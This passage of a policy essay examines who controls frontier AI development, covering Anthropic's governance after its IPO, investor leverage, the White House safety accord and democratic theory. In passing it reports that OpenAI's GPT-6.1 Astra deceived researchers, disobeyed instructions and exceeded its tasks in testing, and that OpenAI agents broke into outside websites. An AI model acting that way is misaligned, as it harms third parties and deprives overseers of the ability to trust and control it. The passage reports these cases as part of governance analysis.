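The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely, and they choose new trustees themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four in office in October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All four are distinguished, but none for work in AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the trust as a body for good governance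 rather than for AI safety.

If the trustees learned that management was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they could not forbid it themselves because, as Popular AI points out, the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They could ask their four directors to block the release and, if those directors refused, replace them with people who would order the chief executive to wait. This could work only if the trustees found out early enough. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, but that right might not cover a release the board never votes on.

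The trust can also lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October. The six remaining directors could have split evenly, and the charter then in force would have given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote.

Outsiders can't easily judge how secure the trust is, because its governing agreement is not public. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees support it. Employees would then matter at Anthropic as they did at OpenAI in 2023, but they would have formal votes and wouldn't need to threaten to leave.

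### What selling shares to the public changes

Anthropic (2026) completed its public offering on 20 November, at $83 a share. Anyone can now buy shares, but shareholders have very little say in what the company builds. Public shareholders divide 49.9% of the general vote with all other holders of ordinary shares, and according to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Lichtenberg describes two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its vote follows the split among the ordinary shares. The special share also disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, though the trust would still keep its seats.

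Such arrangements are common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors who want a stake in a fast-growing company often accept that its founders will run it.

Listing a company on the stock market lets outsiders find out more about it. Anthropic's prospectus describes who supplies it, what it owes and who can vote, much of which a private company could keep secret. Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce its duty to balance profit and public purpose if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People who own no shares cannot sue to enforce that duty, even if an AI system harms them.

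The share price also gives Anthropic's leaders a new reason to consider how investors will react to a delay. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which still leaves them about $4 billion. Impatient shareholders can't outvote the founders, but the founders still lose money when the price falls.

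### Investors and suppliers

By Zinner's figures, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, before extra shares slightly diluted both stakes. Both companies hold shares without a general vote. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of the same kind of share alongside the public offering. Five of the seven sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

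Contracts give these companies more influence. Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to exhibits examined in October in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for it, and now owns part of the company. A revenue target makes it more expensive to keep a finished model off the market, though the investor who sets it doesn't choose the model's abilities. Zinner rightly cautions that having such rights is not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

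A supplier could also interrupt a developer's work. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, examined a deal under which Anthropic gets computing capacity from xAI, a direct competitor owned by SpaceX. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, and PitchBook estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but a smaller developer with only one supplier might have to abandon a training run.

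Anthropic's executives could afford to hold back one model for several months, although the company must keep selling capable models to meet its spending commitments. It has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic already had $131 billion available in October, and Zinner puts the proceeds of the share sales at about $117 billion after costs. Together, these sums would cover that year's commitments more than three times. Anthropic would find it much harder to stop building larger models altogether, because it has ordered the computers for them years in advance.

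### What safety teams and other staff can do

Safety teams usually learn about a problem before the board does, but they depend on managers to act on it. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees warned management that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). The employees had identified a relevant risk, but they could not stop the tests.

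A written policy can give a safety team more influence, because the team can point to a rule that the company has already accepted. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, says that supporters compared the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The comparison is too generous, because Ulysses had a crew who would refuse to untie him, while a company can change a policy it wrote itself. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and that it thinks the whole industry would have to take part.

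Employees can also resign. A researcher who leaves can draw attention to a danger, but the company can hire a replacement. The OpenAI revolt worked because almost everyone threatened to leave at once and Microsoft was willing to employ them. It also restored a chief executive, and employees can agree on that more easily than on which model is too dangerous to train. If only half of a laboratory's staff wanted to stop, the other half could continue the work.

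Employees who leave may also be unable to explain why they left. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed clauses against disparaging the company. According to the post, Anthropic backed off only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. Such clauses matter because a board or government checking executives' claims about a model will often need to hear from the people who built it.

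### Three decisions in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, as saying that it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, adds that it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave up something valuable by shelving the model, which it had expected to work much better without human help.

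OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision, and nobody outside OpenAI had to agree. Its board could have overruled management in either direction. The Foundation's safety committee could have blocked a release but couldn't have forced one. The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of what its own tests find. It is weaker evidence that a developer would stop a whole line of work, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

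The Chinese developer Moonshot intervened earlier, when it chose the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed material about cyberattacks to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Its executives decided that a great deal of hacking ability was acceptable in a model that many people would use for ordinary programming.

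Moonshot's owners could presumably have told it to keep the material in, and the Chinese government could have demanded a stricter limit. But their power over this model largely ended on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights, the trained parameters that determine how it works. Anyone can now download the model and run it, and people with enough skill and computing power can train it on the material that Moonshot left out. If Moonshot later decides that 81% was too high, it can build a weaker successor but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

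On 24 November, Axios described a third choice that is still unsettled in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

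Executives will make this choice unless their boards intervene, using evidence from tests that outsiders mostly can't see. Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but protects much less against a model that misbehaves on its own. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any customer was involved. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

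Outsiders would also have less influence over an internal model than over a public one. Customers can't refuse to buy it, and independent researchers can't examine it unless the company gives them access. The company could still use it to write code, plan strategy or build the next model. A rule that required approval only before release would therefore not cover some of the most powerful systems.

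### The White House commitment

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and AI executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it is voluntary.

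Under the main terms of the accord described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company is to introduce "robust internal controls" and work with an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls are working. A committee of the company's own board then evaluates the internal and external auditors' reports. Görgen adds that each company should name a team to prevent unintended intrusions, such as the one at Hugging Face.

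At OpenAI, an outside auditor might have told the directors about the poor monitoring that employees had complained of, without going through managers who had a launch date to meet. But the company designs the controls, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended. The company also hires the auditor. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds most of the shareholder votes, so the directors who would read a critical report depend on him for their seats.

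The commitment sets no penalty for breaking it, and no public authority receives the reports, as Görgen points out. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" but didn't say what they would be. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry, without defining its powers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body since July, due to launch by early 2027. It would define how companies should report incidents. Recent experience gives reason to doubt that this should be left to them. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

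The signatories accept that turning the commitment into law may eventually make sense. For now, a board faces no penalty under it for allowing a release after a bad audit.

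## Do the people affected have a right to a say in what is built?

Suppose a developer in California builds a model that can handle customers' phone calls. An Australian bank buys it and cancels its contract with a call centre in Manila, whose workers lose their jobs. They had no vote at the developer or the bank, and they can't vote in California or Australia. Someone who thinks this is unjust, even if the bank's customers now get better answers, can argue from three premises:

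1. Anyone who has power over other people's lives needs a justification for it.
2. People who choose which AI systems exist have power over other people's lives.
3. Only authorisation by the people subject to that power, or affected by it, can justify it.

It follows that developers need such authorisation before they choose what to build. A wise board or a generous founder would not be enough.

States clearly need to justify their power, because they can imprison people. A developer can't, so perhaps it owes the public less. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that many of the reasons for making states justify their power also apply to everyone who designs or uses an automated decision system. So neither the developer nor the bank can avoid having to justify itself by blaming the other for the job losses. But the argument can't cover every effect on other people's interests. A baker who opens a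 better shop takes customers from the bakery across the street, and nobody thinks the baker needs its owner's permission.

*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) argues that AI systems should be open to democratic control because they are political in two ways, an idea borrowed from the political theorist Langdon Winner. First, some systems settle a political dispute without public debate. If a welfare office adopts error-prone software whose decisions are hard to appeal, fewer people may receive benefits even though no legislature voted to cut them. Second, AI suits some social orders better than others. Training large language models takes so much computing power that it favours markets with a few very large companies. Such effects can outlast the system. Kentucky withdrew error-prone software for detecting welfare fraud, but social work there remained more automated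 and less skilled than before it was introduced.

These are good reasons to treat some AI systems as a matter for public decision. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that thousands of other algorithms matter too little to justify one, and describes two levels of control. "Weak" control covers only the government's own AI. Citizens must know which systems the government uses, laws passed by elected legislators must govern them, and an authority independent of the executive must supervise them. "Strong" control extends to private systems with large effects on society, and lets the public exclude AI from a field such as child protection.

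### Four things called "democratising AI"

Companies often say they are democratising AI, but usually mean something this argument doesn't support. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase.

| What people democratise | What it means | What it could offer the Manila workers |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | A cheap subscription to the model that replaced them |
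| Development | More people can help design and build AI | A chance to adapt the model or build a rival |
| Profits | More people share in the money AI makes | Compensation for their lost wages |
| Governance | More people influence whether, how and by whom AI is built and used | A say before the model goes on sale |

Stability AI, for example, says that its image generator, Stable Diffusion, will let billions of people create art. It released the model openly, which helped outsiders use and develop it. But people can modify the model to make fake pictures of real people, and one company decided on everyone's behalf that this risk was acceptable. *Democratizing AI*, an essay published by New Global Politics, says that access only partly fulfils democratic ideals, because democracy also requires a fair and equal way of making collective decisions.

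Sharing profits doesn't meet that requirement either. A monarch could divide a country's oil revenue equally among its people and still rule alone. The argument from the three premises is about who holds power, so it supports democratic governance. There may be other good reasons to let more people use AI, develop it or share in its profits, and some of the Manila workers would probably rather have compensation than a vote. But if the developer alone decides whether to pay them, they still depend on its generosity.

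### Who counts as affected?

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces its appeal to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, since otherwise they are likely to be subject to forces they can't control. The principle clearly covers the Manila workers, regardless of their citizenship.

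Many other people are affected too. The bank's customers spend less time on hold, the café opposite the call centre loses its lunch trade, and workers at other call centres may be next. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, list questions that the principle's supporters must answer. Does it apply to firms and families as well as states? Does every interest count, or only especially important ones? Must a decision actually affect people, or is it enough that it probably or possibly will?

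Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, shows why that last question matters. Suppose that only people whom a decision actually affects may take part in it. The Manila workers would then be entitled to take part only if the developer decided to build the model, because only then would they lose their jobs. Nobody could know who was entitled to decide until the decision had been made. Goodin concludes that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

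A worldwide vote would be absurd for a bus timetable but less so for a frontier system that could change how most people work, though no global institution could hold one. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* narrows the principle to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Those would presumably include a livelihood but not a shorter wait on the phone. The paper also presents the principle as a claim about who is owed inclusion, rather than a theory of how to organise politics. On this reading, the Manila workers may still have a claim even though there is no world parliament and nobody has found a good way to honour it.

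The narrower rival, usually called the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people whom a decision binds. If a government ordered every citizen to report their symptoms to an AI app and prosecuted those who refused, the principle would entitle all of them to a say in how the app worked. It would not entitle people to a say if they had downloaded the same app by choice.

By this standard, the Manila workers have no claim to a say in California because Californian law doesn't bind them, even though it can forbid the developer to build the model. A retired Californian who will never use the model can vote for the legislators who make that law, while a Manila worker whose job is at stake cannot. Supporters of the principle can reply that the workers have their own government, which could tax foreign AI services or pay for retraining. This would help, but no Philippine law can make an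 Australian bank keep its contract.

Taken strictly, the all-subjected principle gives the Californian public no say in the developer's decisions. The decision to build a model binds the developer's own staff, who must carry it out, but it doesn't legally bind anyone else in California. The principle therefore supports a say for staff in the company's decisions and for voters in the law.

*Defining the demos* suggests limiting what a group may do to outsiders instead of giving outsiders a vote. Individuals can usually run their own lives as long as they don't injure others, and a group could govern itself on the same condition. Such a limit works well for dangerous models. People in Manila shouldn't need a vote in California to be protected from a model that helps criminals empty their bank accounts. It works less well for jobs. If losing work to a better competitor counts as an injury, hardly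 any invention would be allowed, and if it doesn't, the call-centre workers get no protection.

A tax on AI services to pay for retraining would be a reasonable compromise, but the workers should be heard on how large it is. They have a strong claim to have their livelihoods taken into account, and a weaker claim to an equal vote on whether the model should exist. The claim to a vote would be much stronger if the model put their lives at risk, because money could not make up for that.

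### Should the public decide whether to build?

When companies ask the public about AI, they have usually already decided to build it. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that if AI is as transformative as Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes, "any legitimate democratic process would start with deciding whether to build it". Lovely's main example of asking too late is an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped revise the principles that Claude follows. Anthropic decided what to do with their suggestions and didn't ask them whether Claude should exist. Lovely calls this dressed-up "market research", citing *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025).

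Such exercises can fall short even if the company listens carefully. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that a company that sets the agenda can leave out the options that would most disrupt its business. They cite interviews suggesting that commercial laboratories tend to run quick consultations on narrow questions and seldom involve the public in deciding which problem a product should solve.

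Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "right to AI", which would let people help set a system's objectives, data practices and acceptable risks. Rights to an explanation or an appeal usually apply only once a system has made a decision about someone, whereas this right would apply during design. Mushkani and colleagues give four arguments for it:

- Decisions that affect the public should include the public's input.
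- AI trained on large datasets may miss the values of minorities.
- A few companies that control AI could narrow what people know and believe.
- Society as a whole produces the data that trains AI.

Mushkani and colleagues also compare AI to infrastructure such as public utilities, because it affects all of society, people depend on it every day and it requires collective management. Supporters of private development dispute the last of these points. The argument from data is more useful, because it gives a claim to people in Manila whose writing helped to train the model, even if they keep their jobs. Still, contributing to a product usually earns people payment rather than control. A farmer who sells wheat to a bakery doesn't get a say in what it bakes. But the farmer agreed to the sale, and most people whose writing trained a model were never asked. The argument is therefore a better case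 for consent or payment than for a say in what developers build.

Lovely's argument depends instead on how much is at stake. Amodei has described AI as a general substitute for human labour and speculated that a national security official might call a sufficiently powerful system the most serious threat in a century. Lovely asks whether people would accept an entrepreneur who developed the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) likewise objects that AI companies deploy extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent.

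In a free country people may make whatever the law doesn't forbid, and nobody voted on whether to build cars or the internet. Legislatures that could have banned frontier AI but didn't have arguably permitted it, but their inaction is weak evidence of consent if developers expect to finish before legislatures can act. Amodei said in February 2026 that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's principles, but that he wouldn't do this yet because "the legislative process is so slow". Cars spread slowly enough for countries to introduce speed limits and driving tests after the first accidents. If an accident with a much more powerful system could be irreversible, people need to decide whether to build it before anyone does.

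Amodei has also written that society must have a say in how AI is used. He told CBS in September that democratically elected governments might jointly oversee it, though arranging this would take years. Lovely argues that powerful AI could arrive first, since Amodei has said it might be here as soon as next year. Lovely also says that no public would vote to build it. That prediction could be wrong without weakening the case for asking voters.

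### Do existing institutions already give people a say?

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Democracies already have governing institutions, and new forums would partly duplicate them. Participation also takes time and money, which the people with the most at stake often lack. For example, a single parent appealing a benefits decision is less likely than a retired engineer to spend a weekend discussing the welfare office's software. A process meant to empower disadvantaged people could therefore increase the influence of people who already have plenty.

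Himmelreich adds that broad participation is morally short-sighted, creates moral problems of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. If fraud-detection software falsely accuses poor families, for example, they most need someone to fix the software and repay them, and inviting them to a workshop would not do either of these things.

He also doubts that AI needs separate democratic authorisation. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) reports his argument that AI never has a pervasive impact by itself, because it always works within an institution that already has the relevant power. The Australian bank, for instance, could cancel contracts long before it bought the model. On this view, the public should control banks, police forces and welfare offices, and need not make separate decisions about AI.

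Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines are influential only because of their algorithms. This reply is even stronger for frontier developers, because a single decision about what a model can do may change what thousands of banks and offices can do. Himmelreich's article appeared in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, when this kind of power was harder to see.

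Wielinga and Buijsman also think that people deserve to be heard even if this doesn't improve the result, because others dominate them if they aren't heard. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants thought the division was fairer when they could discuss and change it, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining the algorithm's rules didn't have this effect. This may show that people value having a voice, but Wielinga and Buijsman concede that participants may instead have discovered that the algorithm's division was already the best one. Either way, the experiment measured whether people felt a procedure was fair, not whether it gave anyone the right to decide.

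Wielinga and Buijsman suggest reducing the inequality that worries Himmelreich by paying people to take part and finding other ways to represent those who can't. Payment would help poorer people attend but increase the total cost. Asking 100 people to spend two days on each of 10,000 AI systems would take two million days, or about a year's full-time work for 9,000 people. Doing the same for five frontier systems would take 1,000 days. Himmelreich's objection is therefore convincing for most AI, but much less so for the few decisions with the widest effects.

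Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, also prefer indirect democratic oversight, because they worry that participation would be costly and burden citizens. But they think AI could make it easier for people to deliberate and decide together. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common objections to democratising AI are misconceptions, though they accept that democratising it may have drawbacks.

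None of this justifies leaving the choice to companies. If an elected legislature decided which frontier systems developers could build, that would provide the authorisation the democratic argument requires, without new forums. But the legislature has to actually make the decision, and under the White House commitment of September 2026, company boards still make it.

### Majorities, minorities and inventors

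A democratic decision can also wrong the people who lose the vote. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town where 80% of people are Catholic and 10% are Muslim. If the town votes on everything anyone wants to build, the Muslims probably won't get a mosque, even if they buy the land. Masley calls this homogenising democracy, in which the majority imposes its idea of a good life. Pluralist democracy gives people control over how they are governed but stops them forcing one contested way of life on everyone.

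Masley sees the homogenising kind in parts of the campaign against data centres. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, though opponents say that nobody is asking for data centres. If a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and the rest don't care, Masley thinks it would be wrong to ban it just because more people hate it than like it. This is persuasive. A vegetarian majority, for example, shouldn't be able to close every butcher's shop because it finds meat disgusting.

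Masley also doubts that voting would improve a model's values, because a model that represented the median American would express uncertainty about evolution, and one that represented the whole world would express many views that supporters of democratic AI would hate. Sharing influence with people who disagree can also be hard, as Google found. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, spent two years helping to set up an external ethics board for Google. It collapsed within about a week, after campaigners objected to a conservative member who had made remarks they considered transphobic and homophobic.

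But Masley accepts some democratic control of AI. He thinks the public may demand unusual interventions if AI concentrates power or creates catastrophic risks, just as it may decide whether people's neighbours can have nuclear weapons. How much say the public should have then depends largely on whether a system is more like a mosque or a neighbour's nuclear weapon. A chatbot that helps adults write poems is close to the mosque, because people who dislike it can ignore it. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is closer to the weapon. The call-centre model falls between them, since it threatens nobody's life but the workers can't avoid its effects by refusing to use it.

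Majority rule also has limits in most democracies. Cohen and Suzor point out that constitutional rights restrain majorities, and argue that groups outside a company should be able to contest its decisions. To do this, the groups need to be able to organise, get independent information, and appeal to someone who did not make the decision. Such a system could let a union in Manila challenge the developer without giving its members a vote in California.

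An inventor might object to even this much control. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all four men, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Similarly, programmers who write software on their own computers and sell it to willing buyers take nothing that belongs to the call-centre workers, who never had a right to the bank's business. If everyone affected by an invention had a say in it, scribes might have stopped the printing press and left millions of people without books.

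Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that absolute property rights are especially hard to defend for AI, because many people build AI systems together, often with open-source software and publicly funded research, and sometimes with unjustly acquired data. These are better reasons to tax developers, or to make them pay for data, than to let the public choose their products. Most companies depend on public roads and publicly educated staff, but this doesn't entitle voters to design the companies' products.

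The better reply is that owning property doesn't give you the right to endanger others with it, for example by storing explosives next to your neighbour's bedroom. Even Nozick thought a society could forbid some risky activities if it compensated the people disadvantaged by the ban. The liberty to invent is a strong objection to public votes on ordinary products, but a weak one to limits on models that might kill large numbers of people. Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that democratic control doesn't require the public to guide every technical decision, so it needn't stop innovation.

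### Should experts choose instead?

Good collective decisions about AI require more than technical expertise because they involve values, such as what counts as progress, according to an article published by Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin. Most voters know little about how AI works, which seems a good reason to leave these decisions to experts. But Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks citizens can learn the technical part from experts, provided they hear from competing ones, since a single group could gain control of the process. Some people may also be better than others at reasoning about values, though, so perhaps moral experts should decide.

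*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares democracy with rule by experts, which philosophers call epistocracy, as ways of choosing the values that constrain a model. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether there is a single right answer, so they can't justify a model's constraints by pointing to values known to be correct. Supporters of democracy hope that giving everyone affected a say can justify a choice that nobody can prove correct.

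They might also hope that a large group would choose better. Condorcet's jury theorem gives one reason to think so. Suppose there are two options and each voter independently has a 60% chance of picking the better one. A majority of three voters is then right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

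Steingrüber and Baum warn that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions. They often make the same mistakes because they read the same news, and if each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. The theorem applies to experts too, so a majority of 11 experts who are each right 80% of the time would be right about 99% of the time. It also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that began from doubt about whether one exists.

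Steingrüber and Baum find it more promising to argue that expert rule could illegitimately coerce people. They imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the values its designers gave it. To prefer democracy for this reason, someone has to show that a model's values can coerce its users, that this would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could neither justify it nor prevent it. Steingrüber and Baum see problems with every step:

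- **Coercion.** Users who can easily switch to another assistant or buy the meat themselves are no more coerced than customers of a vegan supermarket. They are coerced only if they can't reasonably shop without that assistant.
- **Lack of justification.** The claim that coercion is wrong is itself a moral claim, so people who are unsure about morality need to explain why they are sure of this one.
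- **Democratic justification.** Any vote needs rules, such as equal votes for everyone, which some people may reasonably reject. And if everyone has to agree on a model's values, they may agree on too little to guide it.
- **Experts' alternatives.** Experts could make sure that people have several models with different values to choose from. They could also use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty.

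The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend one such rule, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each option, a decision-maker multiplies the value that each moral theory gives it by the probability that the theory is correct, and adds up the results. Suppose designers think there is an 80% chance that buying meat has a value of 10, and a 20% chance that it has a value of −100. Its expected value is

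0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

If refusing has a value of 0, the assistant should refuse. The rule handles disagreement in an orderly way, but users might still object to this result. A moral view that the designers think is probably false determines the outcome because they gave it much larger numbers, and they also chose the probabilities.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and democratic procedures may each be insufficient on their own. They suggest combining expert judgement with targeted public input, and adding safeguards against AI monopolies and against models that all share the same values. Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that expert rule would deny peoples the opportunity for collective moral achievement, which is a further reason to involve the public. But as with AI government, other people may suffer while citizens work out the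 answer for themselves.

Having several models to choose from protects users well, and Masley favours it too. But the call-centre workers in Manila lost their jobs because someone else chose to use the model, and they aren't objecting to its values. Several competing models with different values could replace them as easily as one could, and probably at lower cost.

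## Should the choice be left to companies and their customers?

Competition between developers didn't protect the call-centre workers in Manila, but it does give customers a choice of models. Many people think competition is also the best way to decide what developers build. A company can offer a product without first winning a vote or convincing an official, and the product stays on the market if enough people pay for it.

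### The case for the market

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, contrasts two rules for new technology. The precautionary principle requires innovators to get officials' approval before they launch anything new, while permissionless innovation generally leaves them free to experiment. Thierer predicts that the precautionary principle leads to fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth.

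What people buy is often better evidence of what they want than what they tell a pollster, because they have to spend money to buy it. If a translator cancels one AI tool and keeps paying for another, both developers learn something that a committee could hardly have told them. Developers can also try many designs at once. *AI Entrepreneurialism and the Next Technological Ecosystem* (Truth on the Market, 2025) argues that developers can now choose between commercial, open and hybrid routes, which lower the cost of starting and allow experiments "at the edges of the economy". If one design fails, its investors lose money while everyone else carries on, whereas the failure would affect the whole country if a government had picked that design for everyone.

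The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that knowledge of what is useful is scattered among millions of people, so no central body can collect it. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) criticise the market's choices, but one of their examples supports Hayek. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into their buildings, so couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and got worse reviews. In 2024 developers at one delivery platform noticed this and added a chatbot that converts between speech and text. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers, who had more experience than most, began to outperform the others. A national AI plan would probably never have included such a tool.

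Thierer's main historical evidence is the internet. In *Winning the AI Future* (R Street Institute), an August 2025 speech, he notes that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are American, and attributes this to the American decision in the 1990s to let companies experiment without permission. Light regulation probably helped, but Europe also had less venture capital and a market divided by language, so we can't tell from the comparison how much it helped. The internet also began as a government-funded project, so the government had chosen part of the technology's direction before most of these companies existed.

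In September 2025 Thierer told a congressional hearing called *AI at a Crossroads* that America should "try first" while Europe "regulates first". He wants American states to punish harmful uses of AI under ordinary laws, such as those against fraud and discrimination, and to leave its development alone. He adds that paperwork hurts small companies most, because large ones can afford lawyers. His approach works well for a chatbot that gives customers false information about refunds, because someone notices, the company pays, and the developer fixes the fault. But it is a poor way to deal with a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because punishment would come too late.

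Thierer partly accepts this. He wants federal bodies to oversee the safety of frontier models, and in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (June 2026), he and Neil Chilson called for a law on frontier model safety with clear standards. The strongest version of the market position therefore applies to ordinary AI products and leaves room for special rules on the most dangerous systems.

The answer also depends on who the customer is. The Australian bank bought the model that replaced the workers in Manila, so its spending showed what the bank wanted, not what the workers wanted. People with little money have little influence on developers even when they are the customers. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes paying developers to build tools for communities too poor to be a profitable market.

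### Too much of one kind of AI

Some economists accept that markets are good at discovering useful products but think they favour the wrong kind of AI. Acemoglu and colleagues explain the difference with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earned a median of $79,000 in the United States in 2024:

- The Automator guides anyone who can use a screwdriver through a repair. Airlines would no longer need to pay for a trained mechanic's knowledge.
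- The Assistant suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then solve harder problems. It may also let beginners compete with experienced mechanics.
- Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so few people lose by it.

All three could make maintenance cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They think only technologies that create new tasks, like Liftoff, clearly qualify. Such technologies have mattered a great deal, since more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had a kind of job that did not exist in 1940. But most of the new work since 1980 has been professional, technical or managerial, and has not gone to the factory and office workers whose jobs machines took over. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing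 fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

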